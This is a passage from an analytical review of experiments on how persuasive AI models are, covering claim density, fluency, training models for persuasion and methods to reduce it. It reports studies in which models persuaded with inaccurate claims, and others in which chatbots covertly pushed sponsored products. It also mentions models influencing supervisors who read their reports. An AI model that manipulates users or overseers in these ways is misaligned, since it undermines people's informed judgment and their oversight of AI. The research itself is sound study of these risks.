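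DeepSeek-V4-Pro was much better at predicting beliefs (80% correct) and intentions (75%) than at picking the successful reply (62%). Google's much smaller Gemma 27B was worse at predicting beliefs (60%) and intentions (64.5%) but better at picking the successful reply (71%). The reply task used 200 pairs, so some of the nine-point gap between the models may be chance.

Across all 15 versions tested, however, those that scored higher on prediction also tended to be better at picking the successful reply. The correlation was about 0.60 when each version's three prediction scores were averaged. This differs from FACET's result partly because the two studies tested different models. Zamani and colleagues included models ranging from 4 billion parameters to hundreds of billions, and larger models are better at most things. FACET included only leading models, so differences in general ability were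 less likely to produce a correlation. Recognising a persuasive reply is also easier than writing one, and the successful replies were 56% longer on average, which may have helped the models pick them out.

### Does social skill add anything to verbal skill?

None of these tests measured verbal skill, social skill and persuasiveness in the same models. Without all three, a correlation between social skill and persuasiveness is hard to interpret, because models with better social skill may persuade more only because they also explain things better. Partial correlation estimates how closely two scores would be related among models with the same score on a third:

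r<sub>SP·V</sub> = (r<sub>SP</sub> − r<sub>SV</sub>r<sub>VP</sub>) / √((1 − r<sub>SV</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>VP</sub>²))

S, P and V stand for social score, persuasiveness and verbal score. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that social score and persuasiveness have a correlation of 0.70, social and verbal scores 0.80, and verbal score and persuasiveness 0.75. Then

r<sub>SP·V</sub> = (0.70 − 0.80 × 0.75) / √(0.36 × 0.4375) = 0.10 / 0.397 ≈ 0.25

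Among equally articulate models, the correlation between social score and persuasiveness falls from 0.70 to 0.25, so social score would account for only about 6% of the variation in persuasiveness (0.25 squared). If these figures held, a developer who lowered a model's social skill while keeping it articulate shouldn't expect it to become much less persuasive.

The partial correlation is sensitive to small changes in its inputs. If the correlation between social score and persuasiveness were 0.80 instead of 0.70, the partial correlation would double to 0.50. Unreliable tests also distort the result. A social test with few questions or unreliable judges will make social skill look less important than it is. An unreliable verbal test will make social skill look more important than it is, because controlling for the test scores removes only part of the influence of verbal skill.

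### How much can nine models show?

With so few models, even an ordinary correlation is very uncertain. Suppose, again as an illustration, that researchers test nine models and find a correlation of 0.50 between social and verbal scores. To work out the range of true correlations compatible with this, statisticians convert it to a scale on which the error is roughly the same for all correlations:

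z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = 0.55

The standard error on this scale is 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.41 for nine models. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.25 to 1.35, which converts back to correlations of about −0.25 to 0.87. With only nine models, the two skills could rise together very closely or trade off slightly. The same method gives an interval of −0.78 to 0.50 for FACET's Chinese result. With 50 models, a correlation of 0.50 would have an interval of 0.26 to 0.68.

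### Why models are not a population

Even these ranges are too narrow, because the formula assumes that each model is an independent draw from some population. Models have more in common than strangers in a psychology experiment, who have had different parents, schools and friends. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models share much of their pretraining text, are trained in broadly similar ways, and in some cases have learned from the same earlier models. A pattern found in two models may therefore be little stronger evidence than the same pattern found in one. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed most of them, largely because they were near-copies of others.

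A different problem is that release dates can make unrelated abilities look related. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 18, shoe size is strongly correlated with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Among ten-year-olds, the correlation would mostly disappear. Similarly, a model from 2026 will beat one from 2020 at nearly everything, even if the abilities have nothing to do with each other. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different benchmarks, and warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations.

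Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to reduce this problem by grouping models by release date and analysing each group separately. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component captured 92% of the variation in four benchmarks. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers were starting to train models to reason at length, it captured 64%. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, but one would expect such a drop if the new training improved some abilities more than others.

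Factor analysis also requires measurement invariance, meaning that a test must measure the same thing in every model. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) questions whether this holds for language models, which can differ in design, training text and later training. If one model answers by tracking a character's belief and another by recalling a similar story, a correlation that includes both models is hard to interpret.

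### What could training produce?

A general factor in today's models may reflect which skills developers want as much as which combinations of skills are possible. Expensive cars tend to have both good brakes and good stereos because people who pay a lot for a car want both, but a manufacturer could build a car with excellent brakes and no stereo. Customers likewise want models that can program, explain things and deal pleasantly with people, so developers work on all of these at once.

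Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability controls how well a model does at everything, so developers can only raise or lower all its scores together. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires its own work, and scores rise together because developers work on every ability. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's attention to programming agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnell and colleagues found a negative link between instruction training and language modelling, which also suggests that one kind of training can move two abilities in opposite directions.

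If social and verbal skill are related only because developers improve both, someone might be able to build a model with one and not the other. If the two skills depend on the same underlying abilities, that attempt would fail or damage both. Comparing finished models can't settle which explanation is true. Researchers would learn more by making several copies of one pretrained model, giving each a different amount of training in dealing with people, and measuring how well each copy explains an unfamiliar topic and how far it changes people's minds. The copies would have the same pretraining and design, so any difference between them beyond chance would come from the added training.

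## Are there fluent models that persuade poorly?

Researchers have measured how much dozens of models change people's attitudes. Most of these models write clear, grammatical prose, and none of the leading ones appears to persuade poorly. The leading models differ in persuasiveness by up to about a factor of two, but even the weakest changed more minds than campaign advertisements did. Much of the difference comes from post-training and the instructions a model receives, so persuasiveness can change a lot with no obvious change in fluency.

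### Do larger models persuade better?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. People discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a particular view. They rated their agreement with that view from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final agreement with that of a control group that had no such conversation.

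To see what size alone contributes, the researchers took open models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters and gave them all the same post-training, on 100,000 ordinary conversations. They then fitted a line:

effect = a + b log<sub>10</sub>(C)

Here C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, and b is the number of points gained each time C grows tenfold. For these models b was 1.83 (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25), and across all the models it was 1.59. The largest open model used about 5,000 times as much computation as the smallest, so the line predicts that it would move people almost 7 points further.

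Verbal skill and persuasiveness probably both improve with model size, so this gap doesn't separate them. A model with half a billion parameters loses track of an argument much more often than one with 405 billion, and the larger models' claims were also more accurate.

Leading models are a better test because they all write well. Among models post-trained by their own developers, size no longer reliably predicted persuasiveness. Ten times the computation added an estimated 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Outside estimates put the training computation for xAI's Grok 3 at about 12 times that for GPT-4o. Yet Grok 3 moved people by 9.05 points, while the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them by 11.76.

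In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. As far as outsiders can tell, the two differ only in post-training. By the trend line for all models, getting the same gain from size alone would take about 160 times as much computation (10<sup>3.50/1.59</sup> ≈ 160). The share of claims that fact-checking rated accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer version. This is the reverse of a fluent model that persuades poorly, but it shows that persuasiveness and trustworthy explanation don't have to improve together.

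Earlier work had mostly tested single messages. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, describe a study by Hackenburg and others that compared 24 models by having people read one message. The most advanced were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, and each increase in model size added less persuasiveness than the one before. Single messages may hide differences between models, because a model that never receives an objection can't show how well it would answer one. In the later experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive, even though each model had the same command of language in both formats.

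### How much do leading models differ?

Chen and colleagues compared newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the first, run in August 2025, four models argued either that immigrants without legal status should pay the lower fees that state colleges charge residents, or that the American minimum wage should not rise to $15. The researchers compared the share of people who supported the model's position with the share who did in a control group.

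On the immigration question, a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the models raised it by 20.3 on average. Claude Sonnet 4 raised it most (22.4) and Grok 4 least (18.8). On the minimum wage, Claude came first again (15.9), but GPT-4.1 came last (11.7), slightly behind Grok 4 (12.7). A technical fault left the minimum-wage advertisement blank, so the researchers used an earlier study to estimate its effect at 5.9 points. The advertisements were fairly easy to beat, since a typical conversation lasted seven turns and included more than 600 words from the model.

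The second experiment, in November 2025, used newer models and always had them argue against the person's existing view. Compared with the control group, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people who took its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. These averages are imprecise because every model did much better when arguing for the two policies than against them. Claude's effect, for example, was 26.2 points when arguing for them and 11.8 when arguing against. The estimates for the minimum wage alone are more precise. Claude's effect was 16.7 points and Grok's was 10.7, each with a standard error of 1.4, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

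In both experiments, the researchers also varied the instructions. A plain prompt just told the model to persuade. An information prompt, taken from Hackenburg and colleagues, told it to rely on facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues had found this the best of eight prompts, with an effect of 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for a simple request to be as persuasive as possible. Chen and colleagues found that it helped some models and harmed others:

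| Model | Plain prompt (percentage points) | Information prompt (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| *Second experiment* | | |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

In the second experiment, GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. The standard errors for GPT-5 are large (4.0 and 2.9 points), so this drop would be weak evidence on its own. But GPT-4.1 also lost about a quarter of its effect in the first experiment, where the estimates were much more precise. A model's rank in persuasiveness therefore depends partly on how well the instructions suit it.

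To explain this, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten persuasive strategies. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 was unusually likely to urge people to act, for example by calling their state representative. Attitudes changed more in conversations with more of this urging, and less in those where the model directly challenged the person. The attitude change could have led to the urging, since a model may suggest calling a representative only after the person has changed their mind.

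Two issues are also a very small sample. Later experiments on ten British policies do give some support to the top of the ranking, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model they tested.

None of these models is articulate yet unpersuasive in a useful sense. With the plain prompt, Grok 4 had only half the effect of GPT-5, but it still won over about one in ten people who initially disagreed. Even the older version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points on the 100-point scale, while ordinary people recruited online managed 4.7 in the later British experiments. The comparison is rough because the issues were different, but it suggests that a fairly weak leading model is much more persuasive than a typical person who is trying to persuade.

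These comparisons also leave verbal skill untested. All the models can write clear paragraphs, but Chen and colleagues didn't check how well people understood a topic after a model explained it. Grok may persuade less well than Claude partly because it explains less well. If so, even this modest gap wouldn't show that persuasion and verbal skill are separate.

The persuasiveness of today's best models is harder to judge. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. The later British experiments included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. Old rankings may not still hold, because one update to GPT-4o changed its persuasiveness by more than the gap between many rival models.

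### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making models more persuasive. In the first, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. In the second, they used another 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change a person's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the person saw the one the reward model scored highest.

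Imitation added only 0.26 points to the effect of two open Llama models, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Selecting replies added 2.32 points. It raised the effect of the smaller Llama (8 billion parameters) from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Among leading models, selecting replies added an average of only 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that these models' replies to the same message are so alike that the reward model has few differences to select on.

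Selecting among a model's replies doesn't change the model. The small Llama could already write the more persuasive replies, but it also wrote weaker ones. So a model that persuades poorly on average may still be able to persuade well, and someone can get more persuasive replies from it by generating a dozen and keeping the best.

Selection made the Llama models more persuasive but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, while imitation raised accuracy by 4.9 points and barely affected persuasion. Falsehoods may be a by-product of the extra persuasiveness rather than its cause. Telling the larger Llama to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points.

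Training on written arguments can help too. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation, and rated their agreement before and after each text. Depending on their group, they read neutral texts, texts by GPT-4, or texts by one of three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

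| Source of the texts | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Llama before persuasive training | 0.103 |
| Llama trained on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same, with preference training added | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Training on persuasive arguments increased the average change by 73%. Researchers often express such a difference relative to how much people vary:

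d = (0.178 − 0.103) / 0.254 ≈ 0.30

The bottom number is the standard deviation of people's changes within the two groups. A d of 0.30 is fairly small, so the two groups overlapped a great deal. In preference training, a model is given two arguments for the same claim and learns to favour the one that changed more minds. This training added almost nothing (d = 0.03), perhaps because the pairs came from the same collection of arguments the model had already learned from.

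If the GPT-4 result is right, the model is articulate but changes almost nobody's mind. The evidence is weak, however. Dalmiere and colleagues did not publicly preregister their hypotheses and analysis, though they say they had settled both before collecting data. The data also violated three assumptions of their planned analysis: that people's initial attitudes were related to their attitude change in the same way in every group, that the unexplained variation followed a bell curve, and that this variation was equally large in each group.

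A second analysis, chosen after the results were known, contradicts the averages in the table. For a person with a typical initial attitude, it puts GPT-4 0.127 above neutral text and the version with preference training 0.121 below the version without it.

These figures would nearly match the table if one of the two analyses had swapped the labels for GPT-4 and the preference-trained model. In the table, the preference-trained model is 0.129 above neutral text, and GPT-4 is 0.124 below the Llama without preference training. If the table's labels are wrong, GPT-4 was among the most persuasive sources, and preference training undid the earlier gain. The benefit of training on persuasive arguments is about 0.075 in both analyses, so it doesn't depend on which labels are right.

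The result also conflicts with other studies. Dalmiere and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 had a success rate of 64.4% when given personal information about the people it was debating. Those were conversations, and people may be harder to persuade when they can only read a text. But in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, even a single message from GPT-4o moved people by about 7 points. GPT-4 is a very old model, so the conflict matters mainly because this result is the closest anyone has come to reporting a fluent model with no persuasive effect.

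Researchers have also trained models on simulated listeners, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. In Cheng and You's (2025) *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, one model tries to change the stance of another and receives a reward based on

r = v(a) − v<sub>0</sub>

where v(a) is a score for how far the listener's final stance favours the persuader, and v<sub>0</sub> is the score to expect without any message. This training made a Llama with 3 billion parameters about as persuasive as much larger models, and the gain carried over to listeners based on other models. People took part only as judges, with 45 of them checking whether a simulated listener's changes of mind looked reasonable. The experiment therefore can't show that the trained model would persuade people any better.

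### Making a fluent model persuade less

Fluency doesn't determine persuasiveness, since a fluent model can be made more persuasive than usual. But we can't tell from this how much less persuasive a model could become while staying fluent. Clear explanation may itself be persuasive, so a model with no special talent for changing minds could still persuade many people by laying out the facts on one side.

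An experiment on conspiracy theories comes close to lowering models' persuasiveness without lowering their fluency. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk to a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The models argued for the theory in some conversations and against it in others. When the models were free to lie, they could shift people's beliefs substantially in either direction, and people rated the models promoting a theory as more informative than those debunking it. Instructing the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to promote the theories.

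This intervention makes a model much less able to persuade people of falsehoods, and there is no obvious reason it should make the model's language worse. But it should reduce persuasion much less when the model is arguing for something true, or when it can mislead people by choosing which facts to mention. It also depends on an instruction, which anyone who controls the prompt can leave out. Kowal and colleagues found that recent GPT and Claude models usually decline to argue on the most extreme topics, but declining doesn't remove the ability to persuade.

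Hackenburg and colleagues lowered persuasiveness more directly in their later experiments by holding models to human message length and speed. The models' persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, to nearly 10. People also felt that they had learned less, by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. Short, slow messages therefore seem to make a model worse at explaining as well as at persuading.

Forbidding a model to use facts lowers its persuasive effect much further, as earlier experiments on conspiracy theories and elections found. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may harm the model's performance in general, so the drop doesn't show that the facts had persuaded people. This is also the main difficulty in building an articulate model that persuades poorly, because a model that can't cite evidence can't explain vaccines or interest rates very well either.

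Developers could also send the reply that the reward model rates least persuasive rather than most persuasive. If the persuasiveness of a model's replies follows a bell curve, the worst of 12 will on average be as far below the mean as the best of 12 is above it. Picking the worst would then reduce the persuasive effect, which is around 10 points, by about 2.3 points for the open Llama models and only about 0.6 for leading models. Leading models' replies evidently don't vary enough for this to work, so developers would have to change the models themselves.

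One way to do that would be to reward a model for explaining well and penalise it for changing minds:

R = E − λP

Here E is people's average score on a quiz after the model explains a topic, P is how far their attitudes move when the model argues for a view, and λ is the weight of the penalty on P. If a model can explain well without persuading well, training should lower P while keeping E high. If explaining and persuading depend on the same facts and clarity, any λ large enough to reduce P will also reduce E.

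The available evidence leans towards the second outcome, at least for attitudes. In both experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, attitudes moved most where people felt they had learned most. But people can misjudge how much they have learned, and neither experiment tried to remove persuasion while keeping explanation, so this link doesn't show that doing so is impossible.

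If a developer succeeded, the result might not last in a model that anyone can download. The small Llama gained about 3 points with only a reward model and a dozen attempts at each reply. Someone with the same tools might recover much of what the developer removed, unless the training eliminated persuasive replies rather than making them rarer.

### What counts as persuading poorly?

Nearly all these figures describe attitudes measured within minutes of a conversation. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 people from their later experiments, most of whom had talked to a model or a human persuader about ten months before. Among those who had talked to a model, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). In the earlier research, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Measured after ten months, even a very persuasive model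 looks weak, though small lasting changes could still matter in a close election.

Models may also have little influence because few people argue politics with them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects in experiments haven't shown up in the wider world. That is a good reason to doubt predictions that chatbots will soon decide elections. But it is little evidence of whether models can persuade, because even a skilled persuader can't change the minds of people who aren't listening. A supervisor who reads a model's reports every day is far more exposed to its arguments than a voter who never opens a chatbot.

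Changing what people do can also be quite separate from changing what they think. The second experiment in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, with 9,950 British adults, compared eight strategies for getting people to sign a real petition. The effects on support for the petition ranged from practically nothing (0.02 standard deviations) to 0.25 standard deviations, yet every strategy raised the share who signed by at least 16 percentage points. The most effective one, which let the model combine all the others, raised it by almost 24. Giving facts about the issue produced the fewest signatures of the eight, even though it was among the best ways to change attitudes.

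Part of the explanation is that attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with it but needed prompting to sign. If a developer limited a model's use of facts to make it less persuasive, the model might change attitudes much less in tests but still be almost as good at getting sympathetic people to act.

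## Do models persuade by the same means as people?

People who speak well but never persuade anyone are evidence about models only if models persuade in roughly the way people do. A salesperson who misreads customers loses sales, because selling usually means working out what a particular customer wants. If a model can persuade without working this out, weakening its social skill might barely reduce its persuasiveness, even if the model had every cause of weak social skill that people have.

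### AI against expert persuaders

The best comparison of AI and human persuaders comes from the later British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

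The human persuaders included 132 ordinary people recruited online and 87 of the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which positions everyone would argue for. The 19 professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public.

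| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best | £24 | 4 days' notice, 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 paid hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | £30 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

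Every group except the ordinary people competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. The tournament's best and the debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, usually £8 to £10, based on how persuasive they were compared with AI. AI was still more persuasive on all ten policies. Among people who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on that person's group.

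The format may have made the human persuaders less effective, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and canvassers normally work face to face. Experienced negotiators or salespeople might also have done better.

### How much do human persuaders differ?

Within each group, people differed only slightly in how persuasive they were, with an estimated standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates for individual persuaders, counting the coached debaters twice, and none exceeded AI's average. The highest was 9.9 points, four points below that average.

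If socially gifted people are barely more persuasive than others in text conversations, a model without their gifts wouldn't lose much there. But nobody measured the persuaders' social skill, and a group of volunteers is unlikely to include many people with difficulties as severe as EVR's. The spread in persuasiveness is also hard to estimate, because the ordinary people held only about eight conversations each. For the debaters, the researchers detected no spread with their statistical model, so they used the average from the other groups.

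The tournament is a rough check on the estimated standard deviation of 0.7. In a bell curve, the top tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so even a tournament that picked the best people perfectly would have found a group only 1.2 points better than average. The chosen group was 2.5 points better than the ordinary people. Practice and higher pay could explain the difference, or people may vary more than the estimate suggests.

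### What happened when AI had to slow down?

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI's 294-word replies arrived almost instantly. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to an average of about 51 words. The models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers gave each one a new target every day:

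ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned data already collected. If a model averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the data, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words.

Under these limits, AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of fact-checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. People's ratings of its arguments fell by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, and their ratings of how well it understood them fell by 6.8, but they found it 7.5 points more human.

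Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that AI leads mainly because it can pack more claims into a conversation. To test this, they compared 13 groups of conversations, some with people and some with various models, by fitting

effect = a + b log(claims)

Claim density accounted for 89% of the variation between the groups' average effects (R² = 0.89). The relationship was about as strong among the human groups alone, although there were only four of them. Once the researchers took the number of claims into account, AI had no clear advantage over people.

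The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Counting only accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than counting all of them (R² = 0.75 for accurate claims only). People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

### Is it the number of claims?

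The limit on the AI changed how long its messages were, how fast they came and how many claims they made, so we can't tell which of these mattered. A person who waits 92 seconds for each reply may lose interest, and a long message may seem authoritative whatever it contains. When the researchers analyzed the number of claims and the number of words together, claims were more closely linked to persuasion, but this is only a correlation across conversations.

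In the coaching experiment, debaters used a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved people, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more claims per conversation, though their messages were still much shorter than the AI's. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be due to chance.

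This doesn't contradict the claim-density account, because the expected gain was small. AI lost 4.2 points when its claims were cut from 37 to 12. That cut is about 1.6 halvings, so each halving lost about 2.6 points if nothing else mattered. At that rate, an increase of 54%, or about 0.6 of a doubling, should have added about 1.6 points, which is well within the interval.

The tie between the slowed AI and the coached debaters is harder to explain. The debaters' 54% rise was about 1.6 extra claims, so they must have gone from roughly 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5. The slowed AI made about 12. By the same arithmetic, it should have led by more than 3 points. Either length and speed matter more than the number of claims, or each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, perhaps because they chose the one that best answered the other person's objection.

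Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot moved attitudes about as much as AI did in these experiments, yet its typical conversation contained only 7 claims. The two teams used different policies and may have counted claims differently, but such a large gap also makes it doubtful that a given number of claims has a fixed effect.

The first conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues suggests that people need some evidence to be persuaded, but perhaps not much. Shorter replies, with about a third fewer claims, reduced belief by 13.8 points, compared with 10.9 in ordinary conversations and 3.8 when the AI couldn't use evidence or argument. But with around 130 people in most conditions, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points. The claim-density account predicts that cutting claims by a third would reduce persuasion by much less, so the experiment could have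 missed the effect.

The same experiment is also some of the best evidence that rapport matters little. When the AI was told to inform people instead of persuading them, it was much less likely to build rapport or look for common ground (by 1.42 standard deviations), but belief still fell by 11.6 points. The AI without evidence built as much rapport as usual, told more stories and appealed more to empathy, but it persuaded far less. Rapport could still have an effect of a few points, which the experiment was too small to detect.

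Confident wording is another possible explanation. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants to answer quiz questions correctly while a persuader pushed them towards the right or the wrong answer. These participants followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advice 67.5% of the time and human persuaders' 59.9% of the time, although the human persuaders earned a bonus for success. Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than the human persuaders did, and persuaders who used more of these words were more successful.

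But DeepSeek v3 used confident wording even more than Claude did, and it had no significant overall lead over people. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI used less of this wording than human persuaders did and was still clearly more persuasive. Confident wording may help in a quiz, where a listener has little information, but it may not be the main reason that models persuade.

### Persuading without finding out what people think

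A model could persuade by choosing facts that suit the listener or by producing a lot of them. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, designed a game that a persuader could reliably win only by the first approach. The persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals, each of which affects three things, such as the safety of AI and the speed of its development. The target may like, dislike or not care about each of these. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target knows only five.

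The researchers arranged the effects so that the target would choose the persuader's proposal after learning two particular facts, but a different proposal after learning everything. The persuader therefore has to find out what the target knows and wants, reveal the right facts and withhold the rest.

In one experiment, people and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, tried to persuade a simple program that answered questions honestly but never volunteered information. When persuaders could see the program's information and preferences, o3 won 65% of games and people won 22%. When persuaders had to ask for them, o3 won 6%, no better than revealing facts at random, while people won 29%.

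o3 no longer failed when its targets were people. When it couldn't see what they knew and wanted, it persuaded 51% of those playing a role with assigned values and 43% of those using their own values, compared with 34% and 37% for human persuaders. Neither difference was statistically reliable. With people using their own values, o3 revealed 5.1 facts per game and asked 0.6 questions about what they knew or wanted, while human persuaders revealed 2.6 facts and asked 1.3 questions.

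A model that was bad at drawing out what a listener knew and wanted still persuaded people at least as well as human persuaders did, which is nearly the opposite of being articulate but unpersuasive. One reason may be that people often mention what they care about without being asked, so a persuader can skip the questions that the program required.

The evidence has weaknesses. Moore and colleagues excluded more than half the games with human targets, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match their values, leaving 18 to 62 games per condition. Failing against the program might also reflect poor planning rather than a poor grasp of other minds, and today's leading models are far more capable than o3. Social information was also of some use to o3. When it could see the views of people using their own values, its success rose from 43% to 94%, although that difference is no longer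 significant under looser exclusion rules.

### Evidence for a more social route

Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, on fundraising, gives better evidence that models also persuade by social means. They recruited 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. People chatted with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

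Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more. People rated it as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. It also scored higher on all seven ways of encouraging a donation that the researchers asked about, with the biggest lead (15.0 points) on helping people plan how they would act.

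These ratings are weak evidence of social skill, because people who have just been persuaded may rate their partner highly on everything. In the earlier experiment, people also felt less understood when the researchers shortened and slowed the AI's messages. People may therefore feel understood partly because they get a long, prompt reply that deals with everything they said. Researchers didn't slow the AI's replies in the charity experiment, so its ratings there may partly reflect their speed.

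The quantity of information probably doesn't explain the donations either. The researchers told Claude to describe what a donation would achieve, which is a particular kind of information. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, facts about an issue worked well for changing attitudes but produced the fewest signatures. Counting a model's claims may therefore miss part of how it raises money.

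Persuading shoppers depends on yet another mixture of means. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book with a chatbot's help and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot only listed those books first, and 61.2% did when the researchers told it to promote them.

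The chatbots' success correlated most strongly with raising doubts about the other books and describing them in a perfunctory way. It also correlated with connecting a sponsored book to what the shopper had said they liked. This tactic requires some attention to the shopper, but the shopper supplies most of the information. The chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these correlations don't show that the tactics caused the sales.

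### Do the effects of AI fade faster?

In the ten-month follow-up, AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points, 14% of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, 5% of the original, and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The greater durability of AI's effect is some evidence against the idea that AI mostly overwhelms people with claims they have no time to examine, because research on human persuasion suggests that attitudes change more durably when people have thought carefully about the arguments.

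So AI's effects show no sign of fading faster, though the estimates are too imprecise to show that they last longer. The effect on donations was less durable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, the researchers gave people another £1, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people donated. Durability may also depend on the topic, since an earlier study that Costello and colleagues cite found that reductions in conspiracy beliefs barely faded over two months.

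### Which human evidence still applies?

A model may work too differently from a person for us to learn much about it from cases such as EVR, which concern the person trying to deal with others. Research on what changes listeners' minds should apply to models much more readily, because their listeners are still people.

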